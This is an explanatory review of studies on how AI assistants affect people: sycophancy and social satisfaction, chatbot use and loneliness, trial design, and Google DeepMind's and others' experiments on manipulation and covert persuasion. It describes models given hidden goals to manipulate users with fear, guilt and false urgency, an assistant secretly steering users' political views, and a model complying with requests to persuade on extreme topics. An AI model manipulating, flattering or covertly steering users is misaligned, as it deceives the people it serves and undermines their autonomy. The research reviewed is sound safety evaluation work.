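Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to users comparing the AI with the people in their lives. If an AI seems almost as understanding as a user's friends, the friends may seem less special. In the neutral condition, people felt 0.56 points less understood by the AI than by the people in their lives, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic condition. In a mediation analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

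The analysis multiplies two numbers, a and b, to get the indirect effect. The first, a, is the effect of the sycophantic AI on the gap, 0.13 - 0.56 = -0.43. The second, b, is how much more satisfied people are than others in the same condition whose gap is one point narrower. The reported indirect effect is -0.079, so b is about 0.18. Random assignment supports reading a as a causal effect, but not b, because the study didn't randomly assign the size of people's gaps.

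This could produce a misleading result here. The gap is H - M, where H is how understood people feel by other humans and M is how understood they feel by the AI. The sycophantic AI seems to have changed mainly M, since it had no significant effect on H. But satisfaction with one's social life probably depends on H. If each extra point of H added 0.36 points of satisfaction, M had no influence, and H and M varied equally and independently within each condition, b would be half of 0.36, or 0.18. Multiplying by -0.43 gives -0.08, almost exactly the published figure, even though feeling understood by the AI had no effect on anyone's satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues report that feeling understood by the AI did not explain the effect on its own, as we would expect if M had no influence.

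The paper's explanation may still be right, but the experiment is much stronger evidence for the effect on satisfaction than for any explanation of it. The paper also attributes 59% of the shift in advice-seeking to feeling understood, 48% to helpfulness and 34% to positive mood. These shares add up to 141%, so they must overlap.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also give a "mediating role" to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in a machine. *Living with AI Companions* links companionship with chatbots to lower well-being through less contact with people, but the study randomised neither the companionship nor the contact. A stronger test would vary the supposed mediator directly. For instance, researchers could build a neutral AI that shows it has understood the user's feelings but never takes the user's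 side. If feeling understood by an AI makes friends less satisfying, this AI should have the same effect.

### What OpenAI and MIT randomised

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers then measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

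They found no significant effects of the conditions. The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported some, so older accounts of the trial may be out of date. The trial could easily have missed small effects. With about 327 people for each way of communicating, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, though adjusting for earlier scores raises that chance. An effect as small as Kirk and colleagues' 0.06 would almost certainly have gone undetected.

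The better-known result is that people who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot beyond what the study required. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that a year-long study of adults in four countries found signs of both. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* describes OpenAI's parallel analysis of over 3 million conversations and survey of more than 4,000 users, which cannot separate the two explanations either.

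Researchers have to randomise use to estimate its effect. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365. People assigned to the conversations rated them as pleasant, but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

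In contrast, Knowledge at Wharton reports that in experiments on shorter use, a single 15-minute conversation with an empathetic chatbot made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to a person did, and that the benefit recurred when people had daily conversations for a week. Both sets of results may be right, since a chat can relieve loneliness for an hour but still leave someone alone for the evening. The studies also differed in their participants, chatbots and comparison groups, so they don't show that the effect turns negative after the first week.

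The French trial's size is an advantage, but it also means that a very small effect can be statistically significant. In its plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the team calculated that if 8,000 people completed the study, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The team also listed reasons to expect either benefit or harm, including that daily conversations about personal matters might encourage rumination. If they do, some of the harm could come from dwelling on problems every day rather than from using an AI. The trial couldn't separate the two because the control group had no daily task.

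UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

### Do scheduled chats resemble voluntary use?

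Kirk and colleagues paid people £12 an hour to talk to an AI every weekday. In a survey beforehand, 33% said they had turned to AI for company or emotional support during the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Regular emotional conversations with AI were therefore new to most of the people assigned to have them. Ordinary users, unlike participants on a fixed schedule, can leave a chatbot that bores them or talk to it for three hours on a bad night.

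The French participants chose their own tool, which is closer to ordinary life, but they were told to use it daily. Participants reported their own compliance, and the researchers compared everyone assigned to the conversations with everyone in the control group, whether or not they complied. Someone who would have had a personal conversation with AI every day anyway would behave the same in either group and contribute little to the difference. The result therefore mostly reflects people who talked to AI more because they were told to, and is much weaker evidence about devoted users, who are the main cause for concern. One two-week experiment studied habitual users more directly by asking them to stop.

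Payment also affects who stays. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91.2% of those who had at least one conversation completed the final session, and dropout did not differ between the versions. By contrast, *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* cites research in which many users abandoned mobile and wearable devices within weeks or months. If a fifth of users rate a chatbot 40 and the rest rate it 70, the average is 64. Once the dissatisfied fifth have left, it is 70, though nobody likes the chatbot any better. Studies of continuing users can go wrong in this way, while a paid trial keeps people who would normally have left. (Dropout may help to explain why, among continuing users in *Living with AI Companions*, heavier use at the start did not predict lower well-being about a year later.)

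Unequal dropout can also make randomly assigned groups differ. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout across conditions (p = 0.36), but their statistics match a comparison of only the three AI conditions. In those conditions, 15.7% of people did not complete all their sessions, while 10% of the no-AI group missed a survey. These figures count different things, but they are a reason for extra caution about comparisons with the no-AI group. The result for social satisfaction does not depend on that group.

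Scheduled trials are good evidence of what a given amount of use does to a broad group of people. They don't capture a product's full effect, because the product also influences how much people use it. To measure that effect, researchers would randomly assign people to versions of the product, let them use it as they like, and count any increase in use as part of the effect.

### What to estimate when effects change

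A single figure for "the effect" of an assistant can be ambiguous if people adapt to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions, and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They define four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. The table gives people's average scores on a decision task on day 20:

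| Assistant on days 1–19 | Assistant on day 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 |
| No | Yes | 70 |
| Yes | Yes | 66 |
| Yes | No | 55 |

- The immediate effect is what the assistant does for someone using it for the first time, 70 - 60 = 10 points.
- The habituation effect is the difference that earlier use makes while people have the assistant, 66 - 70 = -4.
- The global effect compares constant use with none, 66 - 60 = 6. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
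- The skilling effect is what earlier use does to people once the assistant is gone, 55 - 60 = -5.

A one-day study would measure a benefit of 10 points, and a parallel trial, in which each person keeps the same condition throughout, would measure 6. Neither would show that regular users had become worse at the task on their own, which matters most when testing a claim that the assistant does not make people dependent. Kirk and colleagues measured how people felt about losing the model, but not how they coped in the weeks afterwards.

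In a crossover trial, every participant experiences both conditions in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences between them, so the trial needs fewer participants. But the first condition may still affect people during the second, which statisticians call carry-over. In the example, people who lose the assistant on day 20 drop from about 66 to 55, and people who gain it rise from about 60 to 70. The estimated average benefit would be 10.5 points, although the global effect is 6. A break between the conditions helps only if the earlier effect wears off, and a changed belief or a lost skill may persist. Another common design, which randomises each decision separately, has the same problem.

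Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, in which some people always have the assistant, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Comparing late starters with long-time users on the same day measures the habituation effect, and comparing people who have just stopped with those who never started measures the skilling effect. They designed the trial for single decisions with a fixed algorithm, such as a doctor's diagnosis, but they say the same ideas about changing behaviour apply to language models.

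The warm model's advantage fell from 11 points to 4. General boredom with the study probably doesn't explain this, since it should have affected the warm and cold versions alike. But repeated exposure explains the whole fall only if people meeting the models for the first time in week four would still have favoured the warm one by 11 points. Having a few hundred participants start in week four could have tested this.

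The extra groups would also have required a larger trial or made the other groups smaller. A four-week double wedge with weekly changes needs eight groups: always, never, three starting times and three stopping times. If 2,000 people were divided equally among them, comparing two groups of 250 could reliably detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. That might be enough to study how quickly people tire of a chatbot's manner, but detecting a change of 0.06 in well-being would take far more people.

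## How is a model tested for manipulating people?

Google DeepMind uses experiments on people to help decide whether a model is safe to release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine such experiments, which used the company's Gemini 3 Pro and had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The model tried to change their minds about public policy, investments or health supplements.

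### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. A rational persuader is open about their goal and offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine. A manipulator bypasses that person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A financial adviser persuades a customer rationally when he shows her a fund's past returns, but manipulates her if he falsely says the offer closes tonight, even if the fund is a good one.

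Akbulut and colleagues call an attempt to manipulate someone a process harm, because it undermines the person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does, and the change is bad for them. The European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes, banning certain manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The researchers wanted to measure both kinds of harm, partly because a model's behaviour is what a company can reliably observe before a release.

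Each harm has its own proxy. For process harm it is propensity, the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
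- false urgency or scarcity

For outcome harm the proxy is efficacy, or how much more often people change their beliefs or behaviour than a comparison group does.

### The procedure

The researchers ran a separate experiment for each combination of country and subject, all with the same steps:

1. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy.
2. They either chatted with Gemini for at least five turns or turned over six cards with short written arguments.
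3. They rated their view again.
4. They decided whether to act on it, once in principle and once with money.
5. They answered a survey, then went through a debriefing with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz.

Participants were split about evenly among three conditions. Under explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues to achieve it. Under non-explicit steering, it had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group saw the cards, which also favoured one side.

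In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus (£3, $3 or ₹180) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, then chose whether to ask for professional advice and whether to invest a small real bonus. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects. They could then request a consultation or spend their bonus on a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented.

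Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of belief change. People who started out neutral or leaning towards the model's side counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 40 and talked to a model opposing the policy had to finish at 20 or below. People who started on the other side counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint.

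### Results by subject

The published counts give these percentages, with the three countries combined:

| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Flipped belief | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
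| Commitment in principle | Policy | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Finance | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| | Health | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Commitment with money | Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy, both versions of the chatbot had more effect than the cards on people's beliefs and petition signatures, but the difference in donations was not significant. In finance, both versions had more effect than the cards on beliefs and on investing the bonus. In health, the explicitly steered version reversed more people's beliefs than the cards did, and the other version strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did.

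The paper reports these comparisons as odds ratios. For strengthened beliefs in finance, the odds were 99 to 489 with the cards and 316 to 328 with explicit steering, which gives

(316/328) / (99/489) = 4.76 (95% interval 3.65 to 6.21).

The share of people who strengthened their beliefs nearly tripled, from 17% to 49%, an odds ratio of 4.76. The odds ratio was 1.46 in policy and 1.04 in health.

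Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. For strengthened beliefs, though, this ranking mainly reflects how well the cards worked in each area. Explicit steering was followed by strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but the health cards did almost as well as the model and the finance cards did badly. The health cards presented supposed reviews by other users, including one who was "out cold in 15 minutes", while the finance cards presented analysts' arguments. The researchers acknowledge that the reviews may have been more convincing.

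### Do manipulative cues predict success?

A language model acting as judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies in the policy conversations under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Explicit steering did slightly better on all four outcomes, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If the cues were changing people's minds, explicit steering should have changed noticeably more minds, because it produced replies with cues more than three times as often.

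The researchers randomly assigned the explicit and non-explicit steering versions, so comparing them gives the best evidence for the paper's main finding, that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict success. But the comparison does not show that the cues had no effect. For strengthened beliefs, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points in favour of non-explicit steering to 6 points in favour of explicit steering. For flipped beliefs, the data are compatible with a 9-point advantage for explicit steering.

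The evidence also comes only from policy conversations, because the researchers had not validated the judge on finance or health and so did not count cues there. Those are the subjects where explicit steering made a significant difference, to strengthened beliefs in finance and to both measures of belief in health. Cues may matter more when people are choosing a supplement than when they are discussing a policy they already have opinions about.

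Akbulut and colleagues also compared policy conversations with and without each cue. People were less likely to change their beliefs after appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to after the model maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with what people did.

These correlations are weak evidence about which cues work, because the model's replies depend partly on the user. If the model appeals to fear when facts aren't persuading someone, its frightening messages go disproportionately to people who are hard to persuade.

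Errors by the judge would also hide a real relationship. If they are unrelated to whether people change their minds, then

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between the judge's labels and the real cues.

For example, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1 if the labels had a correlation of 0.5 with the real cues. The judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the harder set agreed with the judge only slightly more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their agreement with laypeople was slightly below chance (-0.046). People seem to disagree about what counts as a manipulative cue when the examples are less obvious, which is a problem for the definition as well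 as the judge.

### What a count of cues can support

Akbulut and colleagues hoped to replace human experiments with an inexpensive test of behaviour, the kind of shortcut that Ibrahim and colleagues had proposed. This would require a strong association between process and outcome. The experiments did not reveal one, so such a test cannot yet replace human experiments on manipulation.

A developer who trains a model to stop appealing to fear has reduced one kind of process harm, and can check this by counting those appeals in the model's responses. The model may still be just as good at changing people's minds, and a model that uses fewer manipulative cues than another may influence people more. Cue counts are therefore better evidence that an assistant does not try to manipulate its users than that it would fail if it tried.

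The count also depends on the user. When a language model played the participant, Gemini used cues in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with people. The rate was still higher under explicit steering, as it was with people.

Some tests count attempts at persuasion instead of cues. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, the research organisation FAR.AI asks models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, some of them clearly harmful, and another model judges whether they try. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all such requests, including on mass murder. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied on uncontroversially harmful topics. A model that argues for mass murder is objectionable even without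 a human experiment, and a model that refuses to try cannot persuade anyone. But the test does not measure how many people Gemini would convince.

### Was it manipulation that changed people's minds?

Efficacy includes the effect of honest arguments. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy". The counts allow a rough separation:

explicit steering - cards = (explicit - non-explicit) + (non-explicit - cards).

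For flipped beliefs in finance, the model's total advantage over the cards was 30 points, of which 27 were present without any instruction to manipulate. For strengthened beliefs in policy, the total was 9.4 points, of which 8.3 were present without the instruction.

The second bracket contains every other difference between a chat and a set of cards. A chatbot can answer objections, explain unfamiliar terms and keep supplying new facts. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of information can matter a great deal. In four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. After coaching, however, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A large effect therefore doesn't prove that a model is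 manipulative, or that it is honest, since even a large amount of information can be one-sided or false.

Health is an exception to the pattern. Explicit steering flipped 14 points more people than non-explicit steering did, a larger gap than the one between explicit steering and the cards. The manipulative cues are the most obvious explanation, but participants also rated the explicitly steered chatbot as more knowledgeable (3.32 against 2.78 out of 5) and more helpful (3.16 against 2.71). The prompt may have made a dull, repetitive chatbot livelier. People may also have rated the chatbot highly because it had persuaded them.

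The non-explicit condition is not purely honest persuasion either. The researchers' definition of a rational persuader requires transparent goals, and both versions concealed theirs. A user who believes that a financial assistant is neutral may be less cautious, even if everything it tells her is true, but none of the eight cues covers hidden goals.

These results don't establish whether anyone was harmed. The policies had no correct answer, and each supplement had advantages. In the UK version of the investment task, participants could turn £1 into £2 if their chosen funds grew by more than 5%, and would be left with 50p if the funds fell by more than 5%. Investing was a good bet on average unless a large fall was more than twice as likely as a large rise. Participants invested in their own final allocation, even if they had ignored the model's advice. The increase from 52% to 62% may show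 that the conversation made people more confident, but it doesn't show that the conversation led them into a bad decision.

The researchers deliberately kept the stakes this low because they cannot ethically cause serious harm to measure it. The low stakes leave a large gap between the experiment and the danger that concerns the company. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects seen in studies have not appeared in the outside world.

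The hidden goal also limits what the study can show about alignment. Gemini had instructions to change people's minds, and it did. This is evidence about what a dishonest company or campaign could do with the model, but an ordinary user wants to know whether the assistant manipulates people without being told to. The closest figure comes from simulated conversations in which Gemini had instructions only to help the user decide, and used cues in 1.9% of its replies. The human experiments had no such condition. Adding one would have shown how much people change their minds after an impartial chat.

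Harm would be easier to identify if the question had a known answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. The model's goal was the same with and without this instruction, so the difference in its effect is a reasonable estimate of how much of the persuasion depended on inaccurate claims.

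Later corrections also reversed the effect of the conspiracy-promoting conversations. Google DeepMind could similarly ask participants for a third rating after the debriefing tells them about the hidden goal and the tactics. This should undo beliefs based on false urgency but leave those based on good reasons mostly unchanged. Some people would probably change their answer because the deception annoyed them, so the participants who had seen the one-sided cards would need an equally frank debriefing.

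### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign, donate or buy. Participants in the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in only 5 of the 12 comparisons in the paper's tables. Americans, for example, were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs about a policy and to donate.

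Akbulut and colleagues infer that results from one country may not hold in another. This is plausible, but these comparisons combine the chatbot conditions with the cards, so they do not test whether the chatbot's effect differed between countries. Suppose that 30% of people in one country sign a petition after seeing the cards and 36% after the chat, while in another country the figures are 20% and 26%. People in the first country sign more readily, but the chatbot adds 6 percentage points in both. Testing whether its effect differs would mean comparing those two increases.

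The policies, funds and bonus values also differed between countries; Indian participants, for example, discussed farm subsidies. The study is still good evidence against setting a worldwide threshold from British data, because the same raw rate of petition signing would mean something different in each country.

### From experiment to release decision

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The added harm is relative to a world without generative AI, so the cards are a defensible comparison here. An alert threshold is meant to give warning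 that a model may reach the level before its next assessment. The company still describes the level as exploratory.

Google DeepMind published much less evidence at Gemini 3 Pro's release than in the later paper. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK, with 421 in the chatbot condition and 189 in the control group. The behavioural outcomes were petitions and donations. The model was more effective than the cards on most measures, but the results were not close to the alert threshold. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation or any other risk it tracks, and was acceptable to release. It based its conclusion about manipulation mainly on efficacy, because the framework focuses on outcomes.

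In that report, Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. This is weak evidence that the two were equally persuasive, because even with 421 people using each model, a simple comparison would have had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 10 percentage points.

The finance and health results became public in March 2026, four months after the release report. By then Google DeepMind had already assessed a successor. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes of belief compared with a non-AI baseline, which is the same as Gemini 3 Pro's figure and below the alert threshold. The card does not give the sample size, the topic or the threshold.

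Without these details, outsiders cannot judge how far the result was from the threshold. In the larger study, Gemini 3 Pro's highest odds ratio was 2.10 in policy and 4.76 in finance, so it would have exceeded a threshold of 4 in finance but not in policy. A company could also lower the ratio by writing more persuasive cards.

The framework requires a new capability assessment before the first external release of each frontier model, and for later versions only if they are substantially more capable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, again assesses harmful manipulation, in about a dozen pages. Repeating the test with the same cards, topics and kinds of participant would show whether the company's models are becoming more persuasive. Showing whether they are becoming more manipulative would also require a condition in which the model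 argues honestly and openly for the same side.

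## Do laboratory effects appear in everyday use?

Participants in the chatbot conditions of Google DeepMind's experiments had to discuss an assigned subject with the model for at least five turns. People using an assistant at home decide when to open it and what to ask, and most never raise the subject an experimenter would have chosen. They can skim or ignore its replies. They also hear from friends, newspapers and other chatbots, and may have forgotten the conversation by the time they make a decision. Each of these differences can weaken a study's external validity, the degree to which its result holds for other people, systems and settings.

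The effect of a conversation can also depend on whether the person chose it. In the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, only some participants chose their own topics. A further paper on the trial states its conclusion in its title, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). Choosing may itself help, or people may choose what suits them.

A laboratory experiment does not become a field experiment just because the stakes are real. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for donations to Save the Children, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money, but the researchers had arranged the conversations. Like Tadepalli, Simon (2026) cautions in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that AI's ability to persuade people in studies may not turn into influence outside them.

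### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a preregistered field experiment to test whether laboratory effects appear in everyday use. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless users switched to Claude Sonnet 5, and new users could import a summary of their preferences from the AI they already used.

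The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants first spent about four weeks getting used to the assistant through small paid tasks. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three arms:

- In the covert arm (1,422 people), the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
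- In the control arm (1,106), the assistant had no such instruction.
- In the single-conversation arm (632), people used the unmodified assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive chat about basic income as part of the final survey.

Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject. The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. The covert assistant could mention it only where it fit the conversation, at most once and in a sentence or two. A second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention sounded forced.

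Conversations rarely gave the assistant an opening to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of participants in the covert arm had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform for all arms, and the share reached 60% by the end of the study. Even so, the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the covert arm's conversations.

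The table compares the result with the open conversation and with an experiment the team ran before the launch. In that experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each had one conversation, either about basic income or about something unrelated. Effects are measured in standard deviations towards the side the assistant argued for. The intervals for the earlier experiment are calculated from its standard errors.

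| Treatment | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.069 |
| One open conversation, same project | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| One conversation, earlier experiment, DeepSeek | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| One conversation, earlier experiment, Claude | 0.82 | 0.61 to 1.02 |

Velez and colleagues also calculated how far the effects would shift a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion would shift it by 1 percentage point (interval -1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). The covert effect on attitudes was statistically significant, but only in the one-sided test the team had registered (p = 0.025). In seven weekly surveys that included one of the three attitude questions, the researchers found no significant effect in any week and no clear sign of one building up.

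The 0.36 figure is the fairest benchmark because it comes from the same pool of voters and the same questions as the covert estimate. Demand effects may still have inflated it, because participants answered those questions immediately before and after the open conversation and knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

### Why was the covert effect so small?

One explanation is dilution. An average over everyone assigned to a treatment includes people who never received it. Being in the covert arm raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing by this share gives the estimated effect on the people who had such a conversation because of their assignment:

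0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

The published figure is 0.068 (interval 0.000 to 0.136), still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction influenced people only through conversations that argued the assigned side. If vaguer mentions of basic income also influenced them, 0.068 is an overestimate.

Decay probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas a participant might have seen a covert argument weeks before the final survey. Effects faded over several weeks in an earlier pilot on the same platform, in which participants discussed social media with an assistant that had hidden instructions either to defend social media or to give both sides. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations that week, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks.

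The main experiment contains a similar hint. The covert effect was 0.10 among people who had given the assistant an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had given it one in the previous seven days. The researchers did not randomise when openings occurred, so these groups may differ in other ways. They also did not find out how long the open conversation's effect lasted, because they cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later.

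Multiplying these factors gives a rough estimate of what they leave unexplained. If a covert argument were as persuasive as the open conversation and reached half the arm, the effect would be 0.36 × 0.51, or 0.18. If forgetting then removed about 40% of it, as it did over three weeks in the pilot, 0.11 would remain. The measured effect was about a third of this remainder.

The most likely explanation for the remaining difference is that the covert conversations said little about basic income. The sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared in the middle of a discussion about something else. The experiment on 1,000 people had already shown that the models could have a larger effect.

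Velez and colleagues also tested whether more covert conversations had a larger effect. They used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings that person would provide. In the covert arm, the third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. The effect on attitudes was no larger where openings were more common. But if every covert conversation had the same small effect, about 0.03 standard deviations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 further than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect that difference.

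However, low power cannot explain the main result. With a standard error of 0.018, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and the interval excludes anything above 0.07. Covert persuasion may have had a small effect, but a large one is very unlikely.

The result applies to a restrained instruction on a single issue. A company could have its assistant argue more forcefully, train the model to be more persuasive or slant the sources it cites. But even with the restrained instruction, participants were slightly more inclined than those in the control arm to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less inclined to continue using it (by 0.11), although they had not used it significantly less during the study.

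A laboratory estimate of persuasion therefore needs to be paired with an estimate of how often persuasive conversations take place. Velez and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Google DeepMind's odds ratios describe what happens once a conversation about the subject has begun, so they would overstate the reach of a model whose users rarely raise it.

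Laboratory and field results should differ less for behaviours that do not depend on a particular topic. An assistant can flatter users in any conversation, and someone who asks it about a quarrel has already raised the subject on which flattery might do harm. The field result on basic income is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the laboratory findings on sycophancy.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. People who abstained for the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus, and those who abstained for one day earned $5.71.

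The one-day control group was meant to make expectations more similar and reduce dropout. The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the control group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | -0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
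| Daily number of social interactions | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Daily time spent working | -0.05 | 0.576 |

The p-value for loneliness implies an interval of roughly -0.19 to -0.01, so the effect could be negligible. The paper's abstract describes the increase in time spent socialising as significant. The gap between the groups did widen significantly over the two weeks, but the average difference between them was not significant. Neither emotional state nor broader psychological well-being changed significantly.

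Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, and many people expect a break from technology to be good for them. But if expectations or the larger bonus had simply made the 14-day group answer more cheerfully, its mood ratings should have risen too. The 14-day group was also more likely to complete the final survey (85.9%, against 74.3% of the control group). Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for this difference, but this is reassuring only if their adjustment captured the reasons people left.

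Compliance was much higher than in the persuasion experiment. Of those who finished, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the control group abstained completely. The comparison includes people who broke the rules, so full abstention might have had a somewhat larger effect.

Two further results make the cause harder to identify. People who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up, although those who had held an account for longer did. The 14-day group was also still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.016). Its members said they were using AI less than the control group, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. Perhaps the ban revived habits, such as asking a colleague for help, that continued after it ended.

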